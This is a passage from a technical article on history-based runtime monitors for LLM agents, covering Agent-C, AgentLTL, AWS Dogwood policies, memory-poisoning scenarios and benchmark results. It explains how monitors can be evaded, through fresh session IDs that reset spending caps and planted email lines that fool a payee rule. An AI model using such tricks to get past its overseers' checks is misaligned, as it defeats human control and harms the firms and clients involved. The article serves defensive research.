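To check the firm's promise to erase a departed client's entries within 30 days, the monitor must itself keep a list of those entries until it receives the erase events. It can then delete their rows, but saved copies of its state will still contain them. If the firm restores an old copy after a crash, it must also replay the erasures. Labels are easier to manage here than ancestor sets. After the firm erases m17, the label on m18 still records that m18 is untrusted. An ancestor set for m18 would also keep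 the name m17, and removing that name would lose the link back to the forged email.

The firm could go further and run a separate monitor for each client. R2 combines events from one session, except for the memory write, which may come from an earlier one. If Acme's sessions load only from Acme's memory store, Acme's monitor needs only Acme's sessions and the labels for that store. For a ledger read, the harness can replace the owner's name with one bit recording whether the ledger belongs to somebody else. This setup works for most of the firm's sessions, but a session for a joint report may load notes from both clients' stores, and its monitor then needs labels from both.

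## How do current agent monitors work, and where does their history end?

A monitor for R2 needs only about 160 MB to cover 5 million memory entries, so storage needs don't explain why most agent monitors start each session with an empty trace. A likelier reason is that an empty trace does little harm for many rules. If a monitor for the payment rule has lost the record of a partner's approval, it blocks the payment until the partner approves it again. Under R2, however, an earlier event makes a later read forbidden, so a monitor that has lost the record of m17 being written allows the forbidden read of Birch's ledger.

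### Rules about one tool call

The simplest monitors need almost no history. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language whose rules each have a triggering event, some conditions and an enforcement action. The accounting firm could write a rule that is triggered by a payment, applies if the amount is over $1,000, and makes the agent wait for a partner to confirm. A rule could also make the model re-examine what it is doing. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) groups AgentSpec with systems that check agents step by step and offer limited reasoning about longer sequences.

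Contract-based supervision can be equally local. In programming, a contract states what must be true before an operation runs and what the operation then guarantees. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies contracts to tool calls. In the paper's online shop, the refund tool has the precondition that the money goes back to the original payment method or to a gift card. The supervisor checks this by querying the order database, so it doesn't need a record of the purchase in its own trace, even if the customer bought the item months ago.

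### Checking a call while the model writes it

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, combines such lookups with temporal rules. Its language has predicates such as *Before*, *After* and *Forall*, which it translates into first-order logic. Simplified, *Before* means

$$\forall t.\ (T_t = P \wedge \varphi_1) \Rightarrow \exists t' < t.\ (T_{t'} = P' \wedge \varphi_2)$$

where $T_t$ is the tool called at step $t$. Whenever the agent calls tool $P$ and $\varphi_1$ is true, it must already have called $P'$ with $\varphi_2$ true. With *pay* as $P$, *approve* as $P'$ and the condition that both calls name the same invoice, this is the payment rule.

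When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace $\tau$ and asks a solver whether the formula

$$[\![\tau]\!] \wedge [\![\Psi]\!]$$

is satisfiable, where $\Psi$ is the whole set of rules. In other words, can the trace so far, including the new call, still grow into a complete finite trace that obeys every rule? If it can't, the proposed call would create a bad prefix, and Agent-C discards it before the tool runs.

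If Agent-C has access to the model's probabilities for each next token, it backs up to the start of the tool's name and generates a different call. Companies that host models usually don't reveal all these probabilities, in which case Agent-C has to prompt the model again. With Qwen3-8B, backing up used fewer output tokens than prompting again: 40% fewer on retail tasks and 54% fewer on airline tasks.

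No algorithm can decide satisfiability for every first-order temporal formula, so the solver may fail to find an answer. Kamath and colleagues set a two-minute limit. Their algorithm releases a call only if the solver returns "satisfiable", so it blocks the call when a rule is too hard for the solver to check in time.

Agent-C's trace starts empty at the first prompt and ends when the model writes a reply that contains no tool call. The solver then checks whether the rules allow the session to end. If a rule still requires something, such as closing a file that the agent opened, Agent-C marks the trace as having ended in error.

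The database lookups partly make up for this short history. One retail rule lets the agent open an order only after it has looked up the customer by email, and only if the database lists that customer as the order's owner. The accounting firm could add a lookup that returns the origin label of a memory entry. A monitor that started with s2 could then identify m17 as untrusted without having received event 3. However, Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' underlying data while Agent-C checks it. Memory managers that rewrite entries in the background would violate that assumption.

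### Agent-C in a shop and an airline

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. They used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. For both retail and airline, they also added 17 tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. The percentages in the table are for runs without Agent-C, except in the fourth column.

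| Model and setting | Obeyed policy | Obeyed policy and finished task | The same, with Agent-C | Did the forbidden task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 | 3.9 |
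| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 | 2.0 |

With Agent-C, every model obeyed the policy in 100% of runs and did none of the forbidden tasks. Full compliance follows almost directly from the design, since a call that fails the check never runs. The forbidden-task result is better evidence, because the researchers listed the harmful actions separately for each task. But there are few such tasks, and the 29.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is five out of 17.

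The gains in finished tasks come partly from the scoring. A task counts as finished only if the agent also obeyed the policy, so Qwen3-32B on its own couldn't have scored above 37.7% in retail. The two stronger models, which broke the retail policy less often, gained 3 to 4 percentage points there.

The researchers also wrote the same policies as AgentSpec rules. With these, Qwen3-32B obeyed the retail policy 84.1% of the time and finished 37.4% of tasks. On airline tasks, it finished 38.7% with AgentSpec and 35.8% with Agent-C. Agent-C also made ordinary tasks take 44% longer than with no guard, an average of 480 seconds instead of 333.

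Each of these tasks is one conversation with one customer. The rule "Authenticate the customer first" is like the payment rule. If Agent-C has no record of last week's authentication, the customer has to identify themselves again, which the shop probably wants anyway.

### Scores for finished runs, gates for running ones

AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez, uses the same rules before and after the fact. Its rules are formulas of first-order temporal logic over the tool calls of one run. Each rule $\kappa_i$ has a weight $w_i$, and a finished trace $\tau$ gets the score

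$$C(\tau) = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}.$$

If the firm had 20 rules of equal weight and the agent broke only R1, the run would score 0.95. This score is useful for comparing models but would be a poor way to report a breach of client confidentiality.

While the agent is running, AgentLTL checks each proposed call against the trace so far. It checks rules such as "every search is eventually followed by a citation" only in the final score, when the trace is complete. The trace contains nothing from earlier runs.

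Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of workflow, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. In the first setting, they only scored the finished runs. In the second, called *block-and-warn*, AgentLTL blocked a violating call and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it unchanged. In the third, called *soft-block*, AgentLTL ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

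Block-and-warn improved compliance in five of the seven models, with the largest gains in the weakest ones. Two strong models got slightly worse. Soft-block was the worst setting for four models, because an agent can't correct its mistakes once AgentLTL has ended the run. Models rarely repeated a blocked call, but the firm couldn't rely on that for R2, since an attacker could use a note to tell the agent to try twice.

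The score can also be used to train a model. Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using a reward based mainly on compliance. Its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 on workflow patterns held out from training. Such training could make violations rarer, but the firm would still need a monitor to find the rest.

### Predicting a violation

The monitors above wait until the agent proposes a call that breaks a rule. ProbGuard aims to act earlier, using a Markov chain learned from agent behavior to predict violations. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Let $p(s,s')$ be the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The probability $h(s)$ of ever reaching a forbidden state is 1 if $s$ is itself forbidden, and otherwise

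$$h(s) = \sum_{s'} p(s,s')\,h(s').$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after loading a note in an Acme session the agent next opens Acme's ledger 90% of the time, loads another note 8% of the time and opens Birch's ledger 2% of the time. If opening Acme's ledger ends the danger, the probability $h$ that the agent opens Birch's ledger first satisfies $h = 0.02 + 0.08h$, so $h$ is about 2%. A firm that intervenes only when this probability reaches 10% would let the agent continue.

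Suppose the chain had a separate state for untrusted notes, from which the agent opens Birch's ledger 30% of the time and loads another untrusted note 8% of the time. The probability of eventually opening the ledger from that state would be 0.30/0.92, or about 33%, and the firm would step in before the read. The prediction depends only on the current state, so it reflects only the history that the chain's designers built into the states. In session s2, they could include m17's origin only if the load event carried a label.

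In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) describes a related system and argues that the useful question for agents is now how probable a failure is, rather than whether one can happen. Probabilities allow early warnings but also lead to false alarms. The estimate could also be far too low if an attack doesn't resemble the behavior the chain was learned from.

### Dogwood, a policy language in commercial use

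Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Dogwood in August 2026 and supports it in AgentCore, its hosted service for running agents. A policy engine in the gateway between an agent and its tools decides whether each tool call may go ahead. Dogwood extends Cedar, AWS's existing language for access rules, which evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones. According to InfoQ, the interpreter first evaluates a rule's temporal condition on the recorded events, then passes the result to Cedar as an extra field of the request.

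Each tool call produces up to three kinds of event, according to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*. A *request* event contains the call's inputs. If the tool succeeds, the service records a *response* event, which contains both the inputs and the outputs. An *error* event means that the engine denied the call or the tool failed.

Dogwood's core is a subset of MFOTL. Of its main operators, "formerly within 1h" is ONCE with a one-hour limit, and "since within 1h" is SINCE with the same limit. Both require a time limit, so the firm's rule about revocable approvals would take the form "no revocation since within 1h an approval", a condition that would stop holding an hour after the approval.

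AWS uses "since within" for approvals that cover a single transfer. The policy permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the latest approval. This works if the agent makes one transfer at a time. But if it requests two at once, neither has completed when the engine checks the other, so both go through on one approval. Checking for requests instead of completed transfers wouldn't fix this, because the policy would then treat each new request as an earlier one and block it.

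### A spending cap, line by line

Dogwood can also count events and add up their fields. Here is AWS's pattern for a cumulative budget, adapted to a cap of $5,000 an hour:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum x for (x: Long), (i: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 1h
        (AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer"::request{
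          eventResource: resource, input.amount: x } && tp(i)))) == spent
    && spent > 5000
};
```

1. The first line selects the calls to which the policy applies, which are transfers by any principal (the user or service making the request). A *forbid* overrides any *permit*. The firm also needs a *permit* for transfers, because the engine denies whatever no policy permits.
2. "When temporal" introduces a condition on the recorded history.
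3. "Exists" introduces a whole number called *spent*, which a later line sets equal to the sum.
4. The sum adds the amount *x* once for each pair of an amount and a position *i* in the trace. Without the position, two transfers of $2,000 would produce identical rows and count only once. It does the job of the serial number that counting rules need in MFOTL.
5. "Formerly within 1h" limits the sum to the last hour.
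6. The next line selects requests for a transfer, including the one that the engine is now deciding.
7. The braces restrict the match to the same resource and copy the transfer's amount into *x*. Then tp(i) stores the event's position in *i*, and the sum becomes *spent*.
8. The policy applies if *spent* is over 5,000.

The word *request* in this policy is easy to get wrong. The table shows what the engine would add up under each version in AWS's example of three simultaneous $2,000 transfers.

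| Transfer | Sum of requests | Decision | Sum of responses | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | $2,000 | allow | $0 | allow |
| second | $4,000 | allow | $0 | allow |
| third | $6,000 | deny | $0 | allow |

Summing requests allows $4,000 in transfers, while summing responses allows $6,000. Summing responses would be a mistake in this policy even without the parallel calls. If each transfer settled before the next began, the sum would be $4,000 when the engine checked the third, because that transfer's own response wouldn't exist yet, and the engine would allow it. Adding the current amount to the sum would fix the sequential case but not the parallel one.

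AWS's descriptions differ on whether a denied call counts toward the cap. *Authoring temporal policies* says the service records a request event for each authorized request and an error event for a denied one. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says denied attempts count too. If the agent follows the denied third transfer with one for $500, the sum is $4,500 when denied calls don't count, and the engine allows the transfer. When they do count, the sum is $6,500 and the engine denies it. The firm can find out which applies by trying the policy in the service's log-only mode, which reports decisions without enforcing them.

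### Where a Dogwood session begins and ends

The policy above doesn't mention sessions, but every event has a session field that the service fixes to the session ID of the current request. A temporal condition can therefore match only events from that session. In R2, the variable s′ lets the rule match a memory write from an earlier session. Fixing the field is equivalent to replacing s′ with s, so R2 never matches event 3.

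According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller, not the gateway, creates the session ID and sends it with each request. A request without one fails if the engine has any temporal policy. A caller who sends a new ID gets an empty history. With ten IDs, an agent could make a $4,000 transfer in each session and move $40,000 in an hour despite a $5,000 cap. AWS warns customers about this and advises them to use such limits to shape the behavior of cooperative callers, not as a security control.

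How serious this is depends on who sets the ID. If the firm's harness takes the ID from the job that a partner opened, and the model can reach the tools only through the harness, a poisoned note can't make the agent choose a new ID. If the agent can run its own programs and call the gateway directly, the note may be able to do so.

Even a reliable session ID would not combine the histories of separate sessions. AWS's tool for translating written rules into Dogwood sets aside rules that the service can't enforce. One of AWS's examples is a limit of ten transfers a day across all of a customer's concurrent sessions. AWS says no rewording can make this rule enforceable, because the service enforces rules only within a single session.

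If the firm permanently used "Acme" as the session ID for all of Acme's work, events 3 and 6 would be in one history. But the service would still limit every time window to 24 hours, and m17 was 504 hours old when the agent loaded it.

The 24-hour limit also affects ordinary work. AWS notes that an assistant may wait until the next morning for an approval. An approval given on Friday afternoon would expire before Monday. The service also allows at most three temporal operators in a policy and 25 temporal policies in an engine. R2 as written would use all three operators, one each for the start of the session, the load and the write.

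Changing the rules also ends the history. When the firm adds or updates a temporal policy, the service invalidates all active sessions on that engine, and the next request in each session fails with an error. AWS explains that the recorded history is meaningful only with respect to the policies in force when the session began. This problem arises when a monitor has kept only what its old rules needed. Invalidating the sessions avoids decisions based on inconsistent data.

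The agent must then start a new session with no history. If a partner approved a transfer at 9:00 and an administrator edited an unrelated temporal policy at 9:05, the partner must approve the transfer again. But the total counted against the spending cap also resets to zero. A firm that edits its policies during working hours might want to block transfers for an hour after each edit.

### R2 with only one session of history

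Agent-C's database lookups suggest a way around the session boundary, which also works in Dogwood. Suppose the agent loads notes through a tool that returns each note's origin label along with its text. The write of m17 is still missing from the history of s2, but the label is now part of the load event. The firm could then forbid cross-client reads like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Books___read_ledger", resource)
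when temporal {
  formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"Books___load_note"::response{
    eventResource: resource, output.origin: "untrusted" }
}
unless temporal {
  formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"Books___open_job"::response{
    eventResource: resource, input.client: context.input.owner }
};
```

The first condition is true at event 7 because the agent loaded m17 earlier in s2 and the tool returned "untrusted". The second condition would make an exception if somebody had opened the job for Birch as well as Acme. Nobody had, so the engine denies the read.

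The session boundary no longer matters here because the memory store holds the one fact that R2 needs from s1. If the harness copies labels to derived entries, the same policy also covers R3. The policy fails if the memory manager drops the label when it merges two notes, or if the agent can edit labels. It also fails in a system like HERMES, where the harness loads memory without a tool call. The firm could handle the monthly count of cross-client sessions this way only if some tool kept the running total.

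### What has changed since August

At its release, Dogwood's open-source interpreter was meant only for exploring and testing the language. AWS has since published the Dogwood Local Engine, which enforces policies on the user's own machine. The engine is part of Strands Box, an agent sandbox in developer preview for Macs. *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the sandbox sends an agent's actions through four checkpoints, one each for shell commands, Python code, tool servers and network traffic. All four write to one event history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read a customer file, however it read the file.

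This makes the history wider, since the hosted gateway records only tool calls. But Zorz describes a history shared between tools, not one shared between successive runs. The history can also miss memory access. If the user grants the agent direct access to a file, the operating system controls that access, and the agent's reads and writes never reach the policy engine. An agent whose memory store is an ordinary folder could therefore load m17 without generating an event. The firm can avoid this by withholding direct access, which forces the agent to go through the shell or Python checkpoint.

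The chip company NVIDIA may follow AWS. Its agent sandbox, OpenShell, is adopting Cedar, and *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives "a path to temporal policies" as one reason. Another is that an algorithm can compare two Cedar policies, for instance to check whether a new version permits anything the old one forbade. The two reasons conflict. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on Dogwood's temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

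AWS's roadmap for Dogwood includes rules tied to calendar time, rules about what must eventually happen, and policies for handoffs between several agents. The calendar rules would help with caps that reset at midnight, but none of these additions would by itself join the histories of two sessions.

### What a shared history would need

Some systems, such as VIGIL, gather evidence across sessions. They have to establish which events belong together and in what order they happened, problems that largely don't arise within a single session.

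The history first needs a lasting name for each principal, client and memory entry, assigned by a source that the agent can't influence. AWS has a token for linking an agent's actions, but the link breaks easily. AWS passes the token automatically between its own gateways and runtimes, but a firm that routes requests through its own servers must add code to forward it. The link doesn't extend across AWS accounts or Regions.

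Names also affect what a rule means. AWS points out that a Dogwood policy requiring two approvals counts events, not people, so one partner could approve twice. A rule that counts distinct names would instead count one partner as two people if that partner were "j.smith" in one session and "jane@firm" in the next.

Every time limit depends on trustworthy clocks. If a caller could set the timestamps, it could make an old approval look recent or move yesterday's transfers outside the window. According to InfoQ, anyone running Dogwood themselves would have to supply trusted timestamps and authenticated events, among other things.

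Timestamps from different machines can be out of order even if no one has tampered with them. Suppose session s1 runs on machine A and a later session runs on machine B, whose clock is five seconds slow. A stores m17 at 12:00:05, and B loads it a second later but records the time as 12:00:01. A monitor that sorts by timestamp would put the load before the write. R2 requires the write to come first, so it wouldn't fire.

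In 1978, Lamport described an order of events that doesn't depend on clocks. One event comes before another if both happened on the same machine in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Machines can track this order with a list of counters, one per machine. Say A's write of m17 has the counters (1, 0), which A stores with the entry, and the start of B's session has the counters (0, 1). When B later loads m17, it compares its counters with the stored ones, takes the larger value in each place, and adds 1 to its own counter, giving (1, 2). The write's counters are no larger than the load's in either place, so the write came first. The write and the start of B's session are *concurrent*, since each has one counter larger than the other's.

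Bollig's Causal Past Logic (2026) applies temporal logic to this kind of order. In this logic, "earlier" events are those that could have influenced the present one, regardless of clock times. This suits R2 well, because a load of m17 always comes after the write that created it.

Lamport's order isn't enough to enforce a spending cap across sessions. If three sessions on different machines each request $2,000 at the same moment, the requests are concurrent, and the order doesn't determine which is third. Within one session, AgentCore's engine orders requests by nanosecond timestamp. For a cap across sessions, some component would have to put every request that counts toward it in a single sequence and check them one at a time, which would slow the service down if the machines were far apart.

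Finally, the log must survive restarts, and according to InfoQ one tenant's history must never reach another. The firm could keep one history per client, identified by the client for whom it opened the session. A rule about Acme sessions that read Birch's ledger could still be checked, because events 3, 6 and 7 all come from sessions for Acme and would be in Acme's history, not Birch's. In Dogwood's terms, this means fixing a client field in every event instead of the session ID, as AWS does now. The hosted service doesn't do this, and it would also have to allow windows much longer than 24 hours.

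## What do recorded agent attacks show about history-based rules?

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos and colleagues tested history-based rules on recorded attacks. They replayed logs from three public benchmarks through MonPoly, without running any agent. From AgentDojo, they mainly used GPT-4o runs: 6,680 with an attack, which succeeded in 1,931 of them, and 123 without one. STAC has 483 attack chains, in which harmless-looking tool calls lead up to a harmful last one. R-Judge has 571 agent records, each labeled safe or unsafe.

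### Five generic rules

The researchers wrote five rules that resemble the payment rule. Each requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. In violation form, the rule about money is

> financial(a) ∧ ¬ONCE approved(a)

A script sorted the tool calls into types by searching the tools' names for keywords. For example, a call counted as destructive if the tool's name contained "delete" and as an approval if it contained "confirm".

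| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
| --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, no attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu all flagged the same 347 chains on STAC. Most of the chains they missed end in an action outside the five types, such as a calendar change. The rules do poorly on R-Judge because the harm there is mostly in what the agent writes, such as unsafe advice, which the sequence of tool calls doesn't reveal.

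A firm couldn't block actions with rules that flag 29.3% of harmless runs. The worst case is AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

In 52.4% of AgentDojo's successful attacks, a rule fired before the harmful call. The researchers count each of these early alarms as a chance to prevent the call, but some probably concerned a payment or message that the user had asked for.

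### Why the rules only detected risky actions

In an AgentDojo run, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone until it finishes. Nobody can approve anything during the run, and none of the benchmark's 68 tools records an approval. ONCE approved(a) is therefore always false, so the rule about money reduces to checking financial(a), and a simple list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts.

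Users in STAC send an average of 2.6 messages per chain, so they have chances to approve actions. But when the researchers searched those messages for permission, they found it before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains.

The script sometimes accepted poor evidence of approval. In one STAC attack chain, the agent calls *search_db*, *read*, *confirm_for_deletion* and then *delete*. The script counted the agent's own call to *confirm_for_deletion* as an approval, so the rule didn't fire. Ferrando warned against accepting the agent's own word as approval.

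The script also searched for "ack" to find tools that acknowledge something, but this matched "slack". As a result, 595 calls to tools such as *invite_user_to_slack* counted as approvals and suppressed every later rule in their runs. Fixing this and similar errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

The shortage of approvals comes from how these benchmarks are designed. In τ-bench, the customer service benchmark used to test Agent-C, users send about seven messages per run, and the policy requires the agent to get confirmation before it changes anything. The researchers found this confirmation before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't measure how well a monitor detects them.

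### A rule about the payee's history

The next rule uses history that AgentDojo does record. Consider two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the transaction list shows that the account holder has dealt with the supplier's account before. In the other, an attacker's email asks the agent to "pay the March difference" to an account that appears nowhere else. The transfer call alone doesn't show which run is the attack. The researchers' rule looks for the payee in the earlier account data:

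> transfer(p) ∧ ¬ONCE known_payee(p)

They wrote a similar rule for AgentDojo's office tasks. It fires when the agent emails an address that didn't appear in any earlier directory entry. The table compares each rule with its generic version. Its results are for single rules, so they aren't comparable with the totals for all five.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
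| Banking: any unapproved transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office: any unapproved export | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office: email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% |

There were only 25 harmless banking runs, so the drop from 44% to 24% is a change from 11 runs to 6. With runs from many models combined, the payee rule cleared 75 of 700 harmless runs that the generic rule had flagged, or about 11%. The researchers also report a tiny p-value for this change, but it is less useful than the 11% because the payee rule fires only where the generic rule does, so it could never have flagged more harmless runs.

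The payee rule is better than the generic one but still raises far too many false alarms to be used for blocking payments. If one banking run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, then in 100,000 runs the rule would flag 70 of the 100 attacks and about 24,000 harmless runs, so only one alarm in about 340 would be real.

Improving one rule also does little to reduce false alarms from the others. When the researchers put both improved rules into the full set of five, the share of harmless runs flagged fell only from 29.0% to 24.2% across all AgentDojo tasks and many models.

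### An attacker can write the monitor's history

The payee rule accepted any account number that appeared earlier in the log in the format of an account record. But the log also contains emails, and an attacker can write an email in that format. The researchers took the 403 successful banking attacks that the rule had flagged and added one line to each log, presenting the attacker's account as an existing contact. With that line added, the rule no longer flagged 94.0% of them. The same change worked in 99.0% of the 203 flagged attacks on office tasks. It was just as effective when the line appeared in a quoted or forwarded message, but mentioning the account in a sentence never worked. The attacker doesn't need to deceive the language model a second time, because the added line targets only the monitor's record.

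The repair is to trust a value only if it answers a lookup that the agent issued:

> known(p) ↔ PREVIOUS (lookup(t) ∧ NEXT result(t, p))

Here t identifies the call. An account number becomes known when the agent has just issued lookup t and the answer to t contains that number. Planted lines don't answer any lookup, and none of them changed a verdict under this definition. The repaired rules flagged the same number of attacks and the same number of harmless runs as the original rules. The original and repaired rules behave identically on logs without planted lines, so the unsafe original would score just as well in a test without an attacker.

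According to Kekatos and colleagues, the repair doesn't cover an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or who controls the tool that answers it. A genuine lookup can also return data that an attacker put there. For example, if everyone who has ever paid the firm counts as known, an attacker could send it one euro and appear in the real transaction list.

Persistent memory creates the same problem, because loading m17 is also a lookup that the agent issued. If the monitor accepts answers from any tool, and m17 contains the attacker's account number in the right format, the repaired rule would accept that number in session s2. The firm should therefore list the tools whose answers count and leave out the memory tool.

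The researchers propose three more conditions: a trusted contact must predate the session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee must have explicit confirmation. They couldn't test these conditions because the logs lack the necessary fields. The first wouldn't help against m17 because m17 predates s2 by three weeks.

### Twelve fields for every event

The three benchmarks record only the order of calls within a run, with no session identifiers or real timestamps, so their logs can't be used to test R2, R3, a seven-day approval or a monthly count. The researchers had to write their own logs to try out rules with time limits. MonPoly gave the expected verdicts on those logs, which shows that it evaluates such rules correctly but not that the rules would catch real attacks.

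The researchers propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event. The table shows these fields for two events from the accounting trace, with some details invented.

| Field | Event 3: memory write | Event 7: ledger read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| timestamp | June 1, 10:00 | June 22, 10:05 |
| actor | accounting agent | accounting agent |
| tool | memory | books |
| action | write | read |
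| object | m17 | ledger |
| recipient | none | none |
| source | outside email | accounting system |
| approval_id | none | none |
| session_id | s1 | s2 |
| state_before | no entry m17 | ledger version 40 |
| state_after | m17 stored | ledger version 40 |
| trust_domain | untrusted | internal |

The existing logs record the tool and the action, and some also record the object or recipient. They almost never record approvals, and never record timestamps, session identifiers, states or trust domains. The harness has all this information when it calls a tool, so recording it would take little extra work. But the approval field will stay empty if the benchmark has no approval step.

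R2 and R3 would need more than these twelve fields. R2 compares the client a session serves with the client who owns a ledger, and no field is meant for either. For R3, the log must list every earlier entry that a new entry came from, and a single source field may not have room for them all.

### A claimed limit on fixed rules

Zhang (2026) argues in *Why Formal Monitors Fail* that a monitor with a fixed set of rules must fail when attacks are too varied. Zhang derived eight rules from 847 attack runs against GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo, then tested them on attacks against eight models. Each rule matches a particular pattern in which a trigger leads to a forbidden tool call within five steps. The monitor caught 75% of attacks on DeepSeek's chat model and 69% on GPT-4o-mini, but only 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

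Let $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$ be the shares of attacks that follow each pattern, starting with the most common. Zhang's bound is that a monitor with *n* rules can catch at most the share

$$C_n = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n.$$

Zhang measures the variety of attacks by entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. It is 0 bits if all attacks follow one pattern and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight patterns. Across the eight models, detection tended to be lower where entropy was higher (correlation −0.87).

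The proof assumes that each rule catches exactly one pattern. That is reasonable for a list of known attack sequences, but Zhang wrongly applies the bound to any monitor built as a finite automaton. Suppose attackers have 100 equally common ways of getting the accounting agent to read Birch's ledger in an Acme session. Under the bound, a single rule could catch at most 1% of these attacks. R1 alone catches all of them, because it forbids the read regardless of what led to it.

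A corollary is wrong even under the paper's own assumption. It implies that one rule can catch at most half of attacks if the entropy is at least 1 bit. But if one pattern accounts for 60% of attacks and four others for 10% each, the entropy is about 1.77 bits, and a rule for the most common pattern catches 60% of attacks.

The measurements also have problems. Zhang took the patterns only from attacks that the monitor had missed, although the bound concerns all attacks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the monitor missed 135 attacks, of which 54 fell into seven clusters and 81 resembled no others. The reported entropy of 2.81 bits is the value for seven equal clusters, so it seems to leave out the 81. Treating each of them as its own pattern gives about 5.9 bits. Counted this way, the eight most common patterns cover 55 of the 135 attacks, or 41%, but the paper gives a ceiling of 27%.

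Zhang also derived new rules from Gemini's own attacks, and these caught no more than the old ones. The 27% bound doesn't explain this result, since it would allow rules to catch far more than 6%, but the paper presents the result as confirmation of the bound.

The evidence still shows that rules derived from attacks on one model can work badly on another. The variety of the attacks may be part of the reason, and the rules may also have failed because attacks on Gemini don't resemble those on GPT-4o-mini. Either way, the firm is safer writing rules about the outcome it wants to prevent than about the steps of attacks it has already seen.

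### What a cross-session test set would need

To test R2 properly, a benchmark would need sessions connected by memory that the agent wrote itself, at least two clients, and logs with session identifiers, times, memory writes and memory loads. To measure R2's false alarms, it would also need harmless runs that resemble attacks, such as joint reports for which the agent loads an untrusted but irrelevant note. Some attacks should target the monitor's record, since only those would expose a weakness like the one in the payee rule.

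No published benchmark appears to have all of this, but several have parts of it.

| Benchmark | Memory links sessions | Several users' or clients' data | Recorded tool calls | Attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MemSecBench* | yes | no | yes | yes |
| *FragBench* | no | no | yes | yes |
| *CSTM-Bench* | only in the stories | no | no | yes |
| AppWorld credential tests | filled in advance | yes | yes | no |

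*MemSecBench* comes closest. In each of its 310 cases, one session plants a false memory and a later session gives the agent an ordinary task. The benchmark saves the tool events and snapshots of the memory. The researchers ran every case with 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The attack succeeded from start to finish in 50.3% of runs, giving about 3,700 recorded attacks in which a memory write leads to a harmful action in a later session. But each case runs in isolation, with no second client whose data the agent could wrongly read.

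*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) describes logs with a session identifier and a timestamp on every event. The attacker is a user who splits a cyberattack into innocent-looking requests and sends each in a separate session, so nothing passes through the agent's memory. The harmless logs are also artificial, because a language model wrote them without running any tools. The detectors scored well, but they may have learned to recognize artificial logs. Mehta and colleagues matched the two kinds of log on several features but left a full check for other differences to future work.

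*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents CSTM-Bench, which has a better set of harmless cases. Alongside its 26 attack scenarios, it has 14 plainly harmless ones and 14 that only look like attacks, such as a long series of routine approvals that ends with one more request. A cross-session benchmark should include both kinds of harmless scenario. However, the CSTM-Bench scenarios are conversations written by a language model, so a monitor like MonPoly would first need events extracted from the text.

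The AppWorld tests by So and colleagues provide the missing user labels, which identify whose account the agent used in every call. But the researchers filled the memory in advance, so R2 has no write event to find, and the tests include no attacks.

Other work could supply smaller pieces. *GateMem* (2026) tests whether people who share one memory can get only the information they are entitled to, and whether deleted information stays deleted, which would help test the firm's erasure rule. *Securing the Agent* (2026) sends 300 queries across the boundaries between three invented tenants, but each query is a separate test. For lineage, *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* recorded 50 chains of four linked entries without losing a link. Ordinary memory benchmarks are less useful for this purpose, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) calls them incomplete proxies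 for testing where memories came from.

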